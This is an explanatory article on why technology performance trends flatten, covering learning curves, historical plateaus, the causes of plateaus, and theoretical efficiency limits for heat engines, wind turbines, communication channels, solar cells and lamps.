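# Why technology performance trends flatten: physical limits, cost, satisfied demand and regulation

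## What a flattening trend is and how to sort its causes

Many technologies improve on some measure for decades and then stop, sometimes for decades more. In human spaceflight, for example, the crew of Apollo 13 travelled 248,655 miles from Earth in April 1970. Nobody went farther until 6 April 2026, when four astronauts on the Artemis II mission passed that mark on their way around the Moon (NASA, 2026). NASA expected them to reach about 252,756 miles, a gain of less than 2 percent in 56 years.

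A performance metric is the number whose trend someone follows, such as distance from Earth, an airliner's cruise speed, the lumens of light a lamp gives per watt, or the cost of a kilowatt of generating capacity. A plateau is a period of years in which the best achieved value of the metric barely improves. The binding constraint is the constraint whose removal would let the metric improve again. Other constraints may exist, but they aren't currently limiting the metric.

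The choice of metric matters a lot. Both record-setting crews were looping around the Moon, so the Moon's distance largely determined both records, and spacecraft could have improved enormously in between without changing the record. Another metric would better show whether spacecraft improved after 1970.

### Ordinary slowing

A trend can slow down without anything having gone wrong. Technologies usually improve exponentially, meaning that the metric changes by roughly the same percentage every year. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses this pattern to model the costs of 53 technologies, each falling at its own rate. *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (Basnet and Magee, 2017) reports yearly gains of 3 to 65 percent across 27 fields of technology. At 65 percent, a metric doubles in about 13 months. At 3 percent, doubling takes about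 23 years, so a slowly improving technology can look stalled over a single decade.

Costs have a second regularity. For many products, unit cost c falls as a power of cumulative production y, the total number of units ever made:

c(y) ∝ y^(−α)

The learning rate is the percentage fall in unit cost with each doubling of cumulative production, or 1 − 2^(−α). It is negative when costs rise. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give α ≈ 0.32 as typical, which is a learning rate of 20 percent.

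Suppose a factory makes 100 machines in its first year, the 100th costs $1,000, and the learning rate is 20 percent. The 200th machine costs $800, the 400th $640 and the 800th $512. If cumulative production doubles every year, cost falls 20 percent every year, and the decline over time is exponential. If the factory instead makes a steady 100 machines a year, the first 20 percent cut takes one year, the next takes two, then four, then eight. By the end of year 16, a machine costs about $410 at the steady factory and about $35 at the growing one.

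A factory with steady output can keep the same learning rate, but its cumulative production takes longer to double each time, so its costs fall more slowly each year. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) makes the general point that without growth in production, the yearly rate of cost decline drifts to zero. Plotting cost against cumulative production as well as against time helps to identify this kind of slowdown. If the points stay on the earlier trend line for cumulative production, costs are falling more slowly because doublings are taking longer, not because learning has weakened.

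This check has weaknesses. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) explains that cumulative production tends to grow smoothly and exponentially, so forecasts based on production and forecasts based on time are usually similar, and past data rarely show which account is right. The learning rate is also very uncertain for young technologies. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), which studies machines that split water to make hydrogen, adds that the forecast depends on whether experience producing one variant of a technology carries over to its rivals.

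Many technologies also improve in steps. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) followed the best commercial product in each of 25 technologies and modelled its performance as jumps separated by flat periods. They estimated that the average wait between jumps was about 20 years for incandescent lamps, 10 for arc lamps and a little over one for magnetic storage. A flat decade is therefore normal for incandescent lamps but would be a strong sign of a real slowdown in magnetic storage. In their five-year test period, a forecast of no change had a smaller median error than an exponential forecast.

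An S-curve climbs faster and faster up to a midpoint, then more and more slowly towards a ceiling. Quite different mechanisms produce this shape, so the shape alone is not enough to identify the cause of the bend. Sood and colleagues describe theories in which a technology reaches limits of size, in which firms move their money to a rival technology, and in which adoption spreads by word of mouth. The early part of the curve is not enough to predict the ceiling either. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) constructed S-curves with ceilings of 0.5 and 5 that coincide exactly until the lower one is halfway up. The same difficulty affects disputes over curves fitted to AI data.

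### A collection of plateaus

Jeffrey Heninger covers 11 data series in *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), a page from the research group AI Impacts, which studies how AI may develop. The series contain 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21 years.

| Metric | Years of data | Start of each plateau (length in years) |
|---|---|---|
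| Farm tractors, average fuel efficiency | 1920–1970 | 1940 (30) |
| Locomotives, average pulling force | 1904–1967 | 1955 (10) |
| Steam power plants, average efficiency | 1920–1970 | 1933 (5), 1943 (5), 1960 (10) |
| Crewed altitude record | 1920–2023 | 1935 (16), 1970 (53) |
| Land speed record | 1898–1997 | 1909 (12), 1939 (24), 1970 (27) |
| Tallest structure | 1950–2020 | 1963 (46) |
| Highest superconducting temperature | 1910–2020 | 1988 (27) |
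| Particle accelerator energy | 1930–2010 | 1935 (5), 1960 (20) |
| Brightest artificial light | 1936–2010 | 1943 (17), 1976 (19) |
| Optical fibre, bandwidth times distance | 1975–2000 | 1985 (5) |
| Longest bridge span | 1900–2020 | 1937 (45) |

Heninger judged all of this by eye, without statistical analysis, and the averages deserve some caution. The 18 plateaus include two periods when accelerator energy grew more slowly but didn't stop growing. Four plateaus last only five years, which is shorter than the usual wait between steps for many of the technologies that Sood and colleagues studied. Others lasted longer than their recorded lengths. Tractors and steam plants were still flat when their data ended in 1970, and the altitude plateau, 53 years old in 2023, continued until Artemis II. The sample also isn't random. The series come from a 1981 book by Devendra Sahal and from AI Impacts'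 own research on sudden jumps in technology, so they don't show how often technologies in general stall. They do show that plateaus of several decades occur in very different fields, and that most of the plateaus in this sample ended.

AI Impacts offers six possible explanations, without assigning them to particular plateaus:

- a fundamental physical limit, such as the Carnot limit on heat engines or a transistor one atom wide
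- exhaustion of a basic design, after which progress waits for a new one
- limits to the scale of the system that uses the technology
- changes in the cost of inputs, as when cheap fuel weakens the case for an efficient tractor
- a shift of research effort, as in the Second World War, when several of the series went flat
- regulation or other governance

### Slowing that comes from the design itself

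Progress can also slow without any outside limit. McNerney and colleagues model a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost, where changing one component also changes the costs of d − 1 others. For each attempt at innovation, they pick a component at random, draw new costs for all d affected components, and keep the new costs only if their sum is lower than before.

With a single component whose new cost is a random number between 0 and 1, the arithmetic is simple. The chance that a draw beats the current cost c is c itself, and a successful draw halves the cost on average. Every time the cost halves, the expected wait for the next success doubles, and after t attempts the cost has fallen roughly as 1/t. In a cluster, several draws have to come out low together, which is much less likely. The cost then falls as

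c(t) ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard a single component is to improve. If production stands in for the number of attempts, γd = 1 gives a learning rate of 50 percent, γd = 3 gives about 20 percent, and γd = 6 about 11 percent. The more interdependent the design, the slower the improvement.

In real designs, some components can improve only as part of a large cluster, and these gradually come to dominate the total cost. In simulations of such designs, the cost stays flat for long stretches and then drops sharply after a rare successful attempt at improvement. On a chart, a flat stretch is hard to distinguish from the plateau of a technology that has reached its limit.

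Costs in the model keep falling towards zero, though, so it can explain slowing and long waits but never a permanent stop. It also assumes blind trial and error on a fixed network of components, while real engineers know something about where to look and can redesign a product so that its parts interfere less. The evidence for the model is moderate. In patents from 27 fields, Basnet and Magee counted six keywords that tend to signal interference between parts. They found a correlation of 0.56 between a field's rate of improvement and the inverse of its keyword count, which leaves more than two thirds of the variation unexplained. They also cite the engineer Daniel Whitney's argument that physics determines some of the interdependence between parts: designers can isolate the parts of a chip from one another because chips handle information at very low power, but they cannot do this in machines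 that carry a lot of power.

### Seven causes of a plateau

Slow production growth or a design with many interdependent parts can keep a metric flat for a while. If the metric stays flat for longer than these would explain, one or more of seven other causes is probably responsible.

A hard limit is a bound that physics or mathematics sets on any device that does the task under stated assumptions. Evidence for a hard limit includes both a derivation that does not depend on a particular design and measured performance close to the bound. If performance is far from the bound, something else is limiting it. No invention can get past a hard limit, but the assumptions can change. For example, the Carnot limit on an engine's efficiency depends on its hot and cold operating temperatures, so a material that survives more heat can raise the limit.

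A method limit applies to one way of doing the task, and another way can pass it. While only one method exists, its limit is easy to mistake for a law of nature. Gains typically shrink as a method approaches its limit, while a rival method has a higher limit or has already overtaken it. Progress resumes when people switch. In Heninger's data on artificial light, the plateau of 1943 ended around 1960 with lasers, which raised the record by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years. LEDs also passed the limits of older lamps.

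A trend reaches a cost ceiling when engineers know how to take the next step but it costs more than any buyer or government will pay. A credible design, a price estimate and a cancelled project are good evidence of one. For the trend to resume, the price of the step must change, or the wealth or motives of whoever would pay for it.

Demand saturation resembles a cost ceiling in that nobody pays for further improvement, but here the reason is that buyers gain too little from it. *Demand Heterogeneity and Technology Evolution* (Adner and Levinthal, 2001) describes customers who have a minimum requirement and pay less and less for performance beyond it. A better product that is already on sale but earns no premium is good evidence of saturation. To distinguish saturation from a cost ceiling, one can check whether each improvement became more expensive to make or less valuable to buyers. A new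 use that needs more performance ends the saturation. Competition can also keep a metric rising in a saturated market, because customers still choose the better of two products at the same price.

When engineers redirect their effort, a product keeps improving, but on a different metric. Checking the product's other metrics over the flat years shows whether this has happened. Sood and colleagues argue that such a shift slows progress on the older metric. In their example, makers of cathode-ray computer monitors competed mainly on resolution until liquid-crystal screens made compactness a selling point. The old metric improves again once prices, policy or customers' tastes make it worth the effort.

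An input shortage is a scarcity of a material, component or skill that holds up progress. The input's price jumps and queues for it lengthen, while the technology itself works as well as before. New mines, factories or trained workers end the shortage, and so does a substitute. Of the seven causes, this one should be the most likely to end on its own, since a high price encourages more production, though a mine or a skilled workforce can take many years to develop.

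The remaining cause is a legal or political limit, where a rule or public opposition blocks or slows an otherwise feasible improvement. The strongest evidence is a working product that the rule excludes, or continued progress in countries without the rule. A trend that bends when the law takes effect also supports this explanation. Further progress then depends on changing the law or public opinion, or on a design that satisfies the objection.

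These causes often act together. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, faced high fuel use, noise rules and a shortage of buyers at the same time. One event can also trigger two causes. If cheap fuel did stall gains in farm tractors' efficiency, it probably both reduced what farmers would pay for efficiency and led engineers to work on other things. The best evidence is often available only after a plateau ends, when one can see what changed just beforehand.

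Removing the binding constraint lets performance improve only until it reaches the next one. Suppose the metals in an engine limit its efficiency to 40 percent, buyers will pay for no more than 45 percent, and the physical limit is 60 percent. A better alloy raises efficiency by five points, and then the trend flattens again. Better metals will not help further, because the binding constraint is now how much efficiency buyers will pay for.

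## Theoretical efficiency limits that technologies have nearly reached

Many of the best-understood hard limits are limits on efficiency, the share of a device's input that it converts into the output its user wants. Physicists and mathematicians have derived such limits for heat engines, wind turbines, communication channels and solar cells. Each limit depends on a few assumptions, and a device that seems to exceed the limit usually violates at least one of them.

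### Heat engines

A heat engine takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and gives off the rest to something cold. Suppose it takes in heat Q_hot at temperature T_hot and gives off Q_cold at T_cold, with both temperatures in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). Energy cannot appear or vanish, so the work is Q_hot − Q_cold. The second law of thermodynamics adds that total entropy cannot fall. The hot side loses entropy Q_hot/T_hot and the cold side gains Q_cold/T_cold, so the gain must at least match the loss. Together these give the Carnot limit:

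efficiency ≤ 1 − T_cold/T_hot

The bound holds for any fuel, fluid or machinery. An engine reaches it only if all the heat enters at T_hot and leaves at T_cold, with no friction and no heat flowing across a temperature gap. Such an engine would run infinitely slowly and produce no power, so real engines are always less efficient.

The most efficient large heat engines are combined-cycle power plants. They burn natural gas in a gas turbine, then use the hot exhaust to boil water for a steam turbine. According to *GE Turbine Powers French Plant That Guinness Calls ‘World’s Most Efficient’*, the gas turbine at Bouchain in France runs at temperatures approaching the melting point of steel. Taking 1,500 °C (1,773 K) as a round figure for the gas entering the turbine, and 15 °C (288 K) for the surroundings, the Carnot limit is

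1 − 288/1,773 ≈ 84 percent

Kelsall's *Siemens’ large gas turbine breaks world record for combined cycle efficiency* reports a record efficiency of 64.2 percent for the Keadby-2 combined-cycle gas plant in Britain in May 2024. That is about 77 percent of the theoretical limit, or 20 percentage points below it.

Part of the gap exists because not all the heat enters at 1,500 °C. The compressor delivers air to the burner at perhaps 475 °C (about 750 K), and the flame heats it from there. For a gas heated at constant pressure, the effective average temperature is (1,773 − 750)/ln(1,773/750), or about 1,190 K. The Carnot limit at that temperature is 76 percent, so the lower average temperature accounts for 8 of the 20 points. The other 12 come from losses inside the plant: friction in the compressor and turbines, warm gas leaving through the chimney, air diverted to cool the blades, and the temperature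 drop as heat passes from the exhaust to the water.

*Efficiency record of combined cycle power plant* (2011) describes a Siemens gas turbine at Irsching in Bavaria, designed to produce 400 megawatts alone and 600 with a steam turbine attached. The whole plant converted 60.75 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity. If the output divided as designed, the gas turbine converted about 40 percent of the fuel's energy and the steam turbine another 20, a third of the energy the gas turbine had not converted.

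The efficiency of combined-cycle gas plants has kept rising. After Irsching, a plant in Düsseldorf reached about 61.5 percent in 2016, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Düsseldorf power plant sets performance and efficiency world record*. GE, the manufacturer, then reported 62.22 percent at Bouchain and, in 2018, 63.08 percent at Nishi-Nagoya in Japan. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Nishi-Nagoya figure is gross, which includes electricity the plant itself uses. Still, the record rose about 3.5 percentage points in 13 years, faster than GE's rule of thumb that a gain of 1 percent normally takes ten years of development.

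Blades that survive hotter gas would raise the 76 percent limit, but by less than one point for every 100 degrees added to the inlet temperature. Reducing the 12 points of internal losses could raise efficiency more, though no plant will remove them all.

### Wind turbines

A wind turbine cannot take all the energy from the air that reaches it. If it did, the air would stop behind the blades and block the air coming after it. The Betz limit is the largest share of the wind's energy that a turbine can capture, reached at the best compromise between slowing the air and letting it through.

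The standard derivation replaces the rotor with a thin disc in a steady, open wind. Let x be the speed of the air far behind the disc, as a fraction of its original speed. Conservation of mass, momentum and energy imply that air crosses the disc at the average of the two speeds. The power the disc extracts, as a share of the power in the undisturbed wind through the same area, is then

C_P = ½(1 + x)(1 − x²)

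A wind turbine that does not slow the air extracts no energy from it. An ideal turbine extracts the most energy, 16/27 or 59.3 percent of the wind's total, when it slows the air to one third of its original speed. *The complementary Betz Theory* (2022) calls this 3:1 ratio of speeds the Betz condition. At their best, large turbines reach 75 to 80 percent of this limit, which is 44 to 47 percent of the wind's energy.

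The Betz limit depends more heavily on its assumptions than the Carnot limit does, and several researchers have recalculated it under different ones. *Theoretical framework to surpass the Betz limit using unsteady fluid mechanics* (2019) drops the assumption of steady flow. *Generalised actuator disk theory* (2025) includes turbulent mixing behind the disc, which helps the air pressure recover there, and finds a maximum slightly above the Betz value of 16/27. In *A wind turbine efficiency limit higher than the Lanchester (Betz) limit*, Morton (2026) accounts for the spin that the rotor gives the air and calculates a peak of 78 percent, the highest of these figures. Morton argues that the classical figure follows from treating the flow as one-dimensional.

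These are calculations, and today's turbines are too far below 59.3 percent to settle the dispute. A bare rotor that measured well above 59.3 percent in a steady, open wind would be strong evidence for Morton. A turbine inside a widening duct, called a diffuser, would not be such evidence, because the duct draws in air from a wider area than the rotor covers, and the turbine's efficiency can look impossibly high if it is calculated from the rotor's area alone.

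### Communication channels

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that a noisy channel has a maximum rate at which it can carry data reliably:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth (the width of the frequency range in hertz), S is the received signal power and N is the noise power. The formula assumes one channel, a fixed average power and random noise with a bell-curve distribution. At data rates below C, some encoding can make errors as rare as desired, but no encoding can do this at rates above C.

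A channel 1 megahertz wide with a signal 15 times as strong as the noise can carry 4 megabits per second. To carry 5, the signal must be 31 times as strong as the noise, and to carry 6, it must be 63 times as strong. Each extra megabit per second takes about twice as much power as the last.

Shannon proved that good codes exist but did not show how to build practical ones, and engineers took about 45 years to come close to his limit, mainly because decoding was difficult. A code protects a message by adding check bits. Longer blocks of data allow better protection, but comparing a received block with every possible message quickly becomes impractical. In 1993, Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and a colleague introduced turbo codes, which encode the same data twice, in two different orders. Two simple decoders then exchange estimates of each bit until the estimates agree. The first turbo codes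 came within 0.7 decibels of the limit, so they needed about 17 percent more power than the theoretical minimum.

Low-density parity-check codes work on a related principle. Each check covers only a few bits, so a decoder can work through the checks one at a time, repeatedly updating its estimates. Robert Gallager invented the codes in the early 1960s, but computers were then too weak for them to be of much use, and engineers largely ignored them until the 1990s. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues simulated a code that came within 0.04 decibels of the limit, which means it needed about 1 percent more power than the minimum. It used blocks of ten million bits, which would cause long delays in a phone call.

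Better codes therefore have almost nothing left to offer on an ordinary channel. Engineers can still add channels. A transmitter and receiver with several antennas each can send separate streams of data along different paths, and a fibre with several cores carries a separate beam in each. Take the channel above with a signal 63 times as strong as the noise, carrying 6 megabits per second. Splitting the same power among four such channels that don't interfere gives

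4 × log₂(1 + 63/4) ≈ 16.3 megabits per second

One channel would need about 1,250 times as much power to match this. Shannon's formula still applies to each of the four.

### Solar cells

Sunlight consists of photons with a wide range of energies. The semiconductor in a solar cell has a band gap, the minimum energy a photon needs to free an electron. Photons with less energy than this pass through unused. The rest can free an electron, but any energy above the band gap quickly becomes heat. A smaller band gap therefore lets the cell use more photons but wastes more of each one's energy.

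In 1961 William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser calculated the best possible result. Guillemoles, Kirchartz and colleagues (2019), in *Solar Energy Conversion and the Shockley-Queisser Model, a Guide for the Perplexed*, list the five assumptions behind it:

- the cell absorbs every photon above the band gap and none below it
- each absorbed photon frees exactly one electron
- the freed electrons cool to the temperature of the cell
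- freed electrons that fall back do so only by emitting light
- the electrical contacts are perfect

The first calculation of the maximum efficiency of a single-junction solar cell, which has one light-absorbing semiconductor, gave 30 percent for a simplified spectrum. *Compositional and Interface Engineering of Hybrid Metal Halide Perovskite Thin Films* (2024) reports a maximum of 33.7 percent under the standard spectrum of sunlight at the ground, at a band gap of 1.34 electronvolts. Both figures are for sunlight that has not been concentrated by a lens or mirror.

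In the comparison of solar cells by Guillemoles and colleagues, the cell closest to its theoretical limit was made of gallium arsenide. Its efficiency was 29.1 percent, and the limit for its band gap is 33.2 percent. The cell was measured in October 2018 and was still the most efficient single-junction cell in *Solar Cell Efficiency Tables (Version 66)* (Green, Dunlop and colleagues, 2025), a regularly published list of confirmed records.

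Silicon, which most panels use, has a limit of 33.0 percent in the same comparison, and the best silicon cell in 2019 reached 26.7 percent. Casey (2026), in *LONGi unveils HIBC solar cell with 28.29% conversion efficiency*, reports that the Chinese manufacturer Longi announced a 28.29 percent cell in September 2026, its third record of the year. A Chinese newspaper article, 苏 (2026), in *28.29%！隆基绿能晶硅电池转换效率再破世界纪录*, puts this at 96.2 percent of the theoretical limit, which implies a limit of about 29.4 percent rather than 33. The lower figure accounts for a loss that Shockley and Queisser left out. Even in perfectly pure silicon, a freed electron can fall back by passing its energy to another electron instead of emitting light.

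Progress this close to the limit is hard to measure. The year's three silicon records, 28.04, 28.13 and 28.29 percent, span only 0.25 percentage points, while Green and colleagues give an uncertainty of 0.4 points either way for Longi's earlier 27.8 percent cell. The same German institute certified several of these cells, so they probably share much of the error, which would make their ranking more reliable than the absolute values. The efficiency figure also depends on the measurement method. pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) gives 28.1 percent for a Longi cell measured with its edges masked, but 27.8 percent for the best one measured over its whole area.

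Tandem cells can exceed the single-junction limit because they use more than one band gap. A layer of perovskite, a family of crystals with an adjustable band gap, sits on top of a silicon cell. The perovskite absorbs the high-energy photons and wastes less of their energy than silicon would, and the silicon absorbs much of the light that passes through. LONGi (2026) gives a theoretical limit of up to 43 percent for this combination. The company's tandem cell reached 33.9 percent in November 2023, just above the single-junction limit, and a certified 35.5 percent in July 2026. Its efficiency rose by about 0.6 percentage points a year, roughly twice as fast as the company's ordinary silicon record has risen since January 2025.

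Tandem efficiency falls as the device gets larger. The 2026 tables list 35.2 percent for a cell of 1 square centimetre, 34.3 percent for one of 261 square centimetres, and 29.4 percent for a module of 1.7 square metres. The best large silicon module reaches 26.4 percent, so the tandem's advantage shrinks to 3 percentage points at module size. Adding more junctions can raise efficiency further. Green and colleagues list a five-junction cell at 38.8 percent, but it was measured in 2013.

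### Why returns shrink near a ceiling

Electric generators and motors have a theoretical efficiency limit of 100 percent. They convert mechanical energy into electricity or the reverse without heat as an intermediate step, so the Carnot limit doesn't apply. The best large machines reach about 99 percent.

| Technology | Limit | Best device | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle plant | 84% at 1,500 °C | 64.2% | 77% |
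| Wind turbine | 59.3% | 44–47% | 75–80% |
| Silicon cell | 33.0% (29.4% with silicon's extra loss) | 28.29% | 86% (96%) |
| Gallium arsenide cell | 33.2% | 29.1% | 88% |
| Perovskite–silicon tandem | 43% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Large generator or motor | 100% | about 99% | 99% |

Eliminating every loss in a machine that wastes 2 percent of its energy would raise its efficiency by only 2 percentage points. Efficiency cannot exceed 100 percent, so it cannot keep improving exponentially. A machine that started at 50 percent efficiency and improved by 3 percent a year would reach that limit after about 23 years.

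Efficiency gains slow well before a technology reaches its theoretical limit. Suppose engineers halve a generator's losses every 20 years, from 8 percent to 4, then 2, then 1. Efficiency rises from 92 percent to 96, 98 and 99, so the gains are 4 points, then 2, then 1. Losses fall by the same proportion in each period, but a chart of efficiency makes progress appear to be running out. For any metric with a known ceiling, a plot of the remaining gap is useful too.

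Small remaining losses can still matter because they produce heat. Cutting a 1,000-megawatt generator's losses from 2 percent to 1 percent adds only about 1 percent to its electricity output, but it halves the roughly 20 megawatts of heat that the cooling system has to remove. The last losses tend to be expensive to eliminate, however. Thicker copper windings, for example, have less resistance, but they make the machine larger and more expensive. At some point the electricity saved is worth less than the extra copper, so efficiency levels off slightly below the physical limit.

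### Are limits always broken?

Tandem solar cells have passed the Shockley–Queisser limit of 33.7 percent by using two band gaps. Guillemoles and colleagues explain that the limit applies only under its five assumptions, and that a cell can exceed it only by getting around at least one of them, as a tandem does. People often object to arguments from theoretical limits because engineers have broken many limits that experts announced, but the tandem record gives this objection less support than it seems to.

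*A Silicon-Singlet Fission Parallel Tandem Solar Cell Exceeding 100% External Quantum Efficiency* (2015) also appears to report a violation of a physical limit. External quantum efficiency is the number of electrons a cell delivers for each photon that hits it. In singlet fission, one high-energy photon produces two excited states, each with about half the energy, and each can free an electron. The cell can therefore deliver more than one electron per photon, but no more energy than the light brought in. Similarly, a heat pump can deliver three units of heat for each unit of electricity because it also moves heat from the outdoor air, which the usual efficiency figure doesn't count as an input.

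Engineers are more likely to get past an efficiency limit that rests on many assumptions than one that rests on few. In solar power, the limit is 33.7 percent for a single-junction cell and about 43 percent for a perovskite–silicon tandem. Any device that works as a heat engine between the Sun's surface, at about 5,800 K, and a cell at 300 K has a Carnot limit of 95 percent, and conservation of energy limits every device to 100 percent. Engineers have passed the first of these limits and may well pass the second by adding more junctions. No one has passed the last two, and a device that did would contradict well-tested laws of thermodynamics. When someone claims that a technology is about to reach a limit or has broken one, it helps to list the limit's assumptions and ask which of them engineers could change.

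### Efficiency is not cost or output

A technology can keep improving in other ways when its efficiency is limited. The Betz limit caps the share of the wind's energy that a rotor can capture, but at the same efficiency, doubling the length of the blades quadruples the area they sweep and the power they produce. Gas plants have also grown. Irsching's design output was 600 megawatts and Keadby-2 produces almost 850, so output rose by about 40 percent between the two records, while efficiency rose by less than 6 percent.

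Cost can keep falling too, through cheaper materials, larger factories and longer-lasting products, as the price of solar modules has for most of its history. Higher efficiency also lowers cost, because a more efficient panel needs less glass, land and labour for the same power. According to the Chinese report on Longi's record, each extra percentage point of cell efficiency saves more than 5 percent of the cost. Only about one point remains before silicon's own limit, so further cuts in the cost of ordinary silicon cells will have to come mostly from manufacturing and installation.

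## Lighting: each kind of lamp reached its own limit

Efficiency is harder to define for a lamp than for a generator, because the eye sees some colours much better than others and cannot see infrared. The lumen is a unit of light weighted by the eye's sensitivity to each wavelength. Luminous efficacy is the number of lumens a lamp produces per watt of electricity (lm/W).

*Maximum Spectral Luminous Efficacy of White Light* (Murphy, 2013) starts from a maximum of 683 lumens per watt, which a lamp would reach if it turned all its electricity into green light at 555 nanometres, where the eye is most sensitive. At 633 nanometres, the red of a common laser, the eye is 23.5 percent as sensitive, so a watt of light gives 160 lumens.

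White light needs red and blue as well as green, so its maximum is lower. The maximum depends on how natural colours have to look, which lighting engineers score with a colour rendering index that goes up to 100. Murphy puts it at about 250 lm/W for a spectrum that covers almost everything the eye can see, and about 370 lm/W for a warm light without the deepest reds and blues. The US Department of Energy's *2022 Solid-State Lighting* (2022) uses about 414 lm/W. Figures this high are possible if a lamp mixes a few narrow bands of colour, but Murphy notes that in one such four-colour design, colours looked unacceptable when the strengths of the bands were off by 10 percent.

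### Why the filament lamp stalled

An incandescent lamp passes a current through a thin wire, the filament, until it glows. Any hot body radiates across a wide range of wavelengths, and the peak shifts to shorter wavelengths as the body gets hotter. An ordinary filament runs at around 2,800 K, and its radiation peaks at about 1,030 nanometres. The eye sees almost nothing beyond 700 nanometres. The filament turns nearly all its electricity into radiation, but most of this is infrared.

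For an ideal hot body at temperature T,

efficacy = 683 × ∫ V(λ) B(λ, T) dλ

where V is the eye's sensitivity at wavelength λ, equal to 1 at 555 nanometres, and B is the share of the body's radiation at that wavelength. At 2,800 K, Murphy finds 15 lm/W, with 6 percent of the radiation in the visible range. The same formula gives about 21 lm/W at 3,000 K, so a filament only 7 percent hotter is about 40 percent better.

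Tungsten has the highest melting point of any metal, 3,695 K. At that temperature, the formula for an ideal hot body gives 44 lm/W. Tungsten emits a larger share of its radiation as visible light than an ideal hot body does, so its limit is around 50 lm/W. A filament that could not melt would be most efficient at 6,640 K but would still give only 96 lm/W, and tungsten boils below that temperature.

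Bulb filaments ran far below their melting point because hot tungsten evaporates. The evaporated metal blackens the glass and leaves thin spots in the wire, which get hotter and evaporate faster until the wire breaks. As a rule of thumb, raising a bulb's voltage by 5 percent improves its efficacy by about 9 percent and halves its life. A 100-watt bulb might cost 50 cents, last 1,000 hours and use $10 of electricity. A hotter bulb giving the same light would save about 80 cents of electricity over that time, but its owner would have to buy and fit a second bulb, so there was little to gain from running bulbs hotter.

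The early gains came from finding ways to run the wire hotter. Tungsten replaced carbon, which evaporates too quickly at high temperatures. Manufacturers then filled the bulb with inert gas to slow evaporation, and coiled the wire so that it lost less heat to the gas. Halogen lamps added a gas that carries evaporated tungsten back to the filament. These figures are typical values, because efficacy also depends on the size of the lamp:

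| Lamp | Date | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon filament | 1880s | 2–3 |
| Improved carbon filament | 1900 | about 4 |
| Tungsten filament in a vacuum | 1910 | about 8 |
| Coiled tungsten filament in gas | 1920 | about 12 |
| Ordinary tungsten bulb | 2014 | about 16 |
| Halogen lamp | from the 1960s | about 20 |
| Early fluorescent tube | 1940 | 35–50 |
| Best fluorescent tubes | 2000s | about 100 |
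| White LED package | mid-2000s | 35 |
| White LED package | 2010 | 85 |
| White LED package | 2020 | 185 |

Filament lamps roughly quintupled in efficacy in their first 40 years and gained about a third in the next 94.

Fluorescent lamps avoid the filament's limit because their light doesn't come from a hot body. A current through mercury vapour produces ultraviolet light, mostly at 254 nanometres, and a phosphor on the glass absorbs it and emits visible light. Each ultraviolet photon carries more than twice the energy of a visible photon but usually produces only one, so more than half the energy becomes heat. Murphy measured the spectrum of a compact fluorescent lamp and found that its light carried 349 lumens per watt of radiation. The loss in the phosphor reduces the limit for such a lamp to about 160 lm/W. The mercury vapour turns only about 60 percent of the electricity into ultraviolet,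 which lowers the limit further to about 95 lm/W, close to what the best tubes achieve.

### The missing blue

A light-emitting diode (LED) works like a solar cell in reverse. Electrons drop across the band gap of a semiconductor and release energy as photons. The size of the band gap sets the colour, so the chip emits a narrow band of visible light and almost no infrared. The chip loses some energy as heat, but the heat plays no part in making the light.

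Engineers had red and green LEDs for almost half a century before LED lamps became common, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2014) noted when it awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics for the blue LED. White light needs a blue component, which a phosphor can't make from red or green light because it turns photons into photons of lower energy. A blue chip coated with phosphor produces white light because some of the blue escapes and the phosphor converts the rest to green, yellow and red. Mixing light from separate red, green and blue chips also makes white, but still requires a blue chip.

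A blue LED needs a semiconductor with a wide band gap. Gallium nitride was the best candidate, but it was very hard to grow good crystals of it and give them the electrical properties a diode requires. Scientists and industry failed to solve the problem for three decades, according to Electronic Specifier's *Blue LED creators awarded Nobel Prize in Physics*. Isamu Akasaki, Hiroshi Amano and Shuji Nakamura produced bright blue light in the early 1990s. White LED packages (the chip, its phosphor and their casing) then improved from about 35 lm/W to well over 200 lm/W in roughly fifteen years.

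### What still limits LEDs

Part of the remaining loss is in the phosphor. When it turns a blue photon at 450 nanometres into a red one at 610, about a quarter of the energy becomes heat. Red phosphors also emit some light so deep in the red that the eye barely sees it. Raising the colour rendering index from 80 to 90 lowers efficacy by about 10 percent in theory and, by the US Department of Energy's estimate, 15 to 20 percent in practice.

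An LED's efficiency also falls at high current, an effect engineers call droop. Electrons crowd together in the light-emitting layer, and more of them lose their energy to other electrons, as in a silicon solar cell. A manufacturer can avoid droop by using more chips and running each at a lower current, but this costs more. In 2020, the cheapest common packages cost about $0.60 per thousand lumens and the most efficient about $4.

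Green LEDs are much less efficient than blue ones. The International Solid-State Lighting Alliance's *SSL Industry Report 2025* (2025) describes blue and red LEDs that convert about 80 percent of their electricity into light, and a commercial green LED that converts only 19 percent at high current. Electrons in a green LED take roughly ten times as long to emit photons as those in a blue one, so they crowd together more and efficiency starts to fall at a lower current. One Chinese team's green LED reached 60 percent efficiency at very low current, but less than 30 percent at a more practical current.

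The weak green chips matter most for colour-mixed LEDs, which combine chips of several colours without a phosphor. The US Department of Energy's 2022 figures for packages, in lumens per watt at a standard current and temperature, are:

| Type of white LED | Achieved in 2020 | Projected for 2025 | Projected for 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue chip with phosphor, cool white | 185 | 228 | 250 |
| Blue chip with phosphor, warm white | 165 | 210 | 250 |
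| Colour-mixed | 138 | 204 | 336 |

By these figures, phosphor-converted LEDs could still improve by 35 to 50 percent, and colour-mixed ones could become about 2.4 times as good. The projections deserve some caution because the department fitted S-curves and assumed that chips of every colour would eventually reach 90 percent efficiency. A commercial green chip was 19 percent efficient in 2025, so progress towards 90 percent looks slow.

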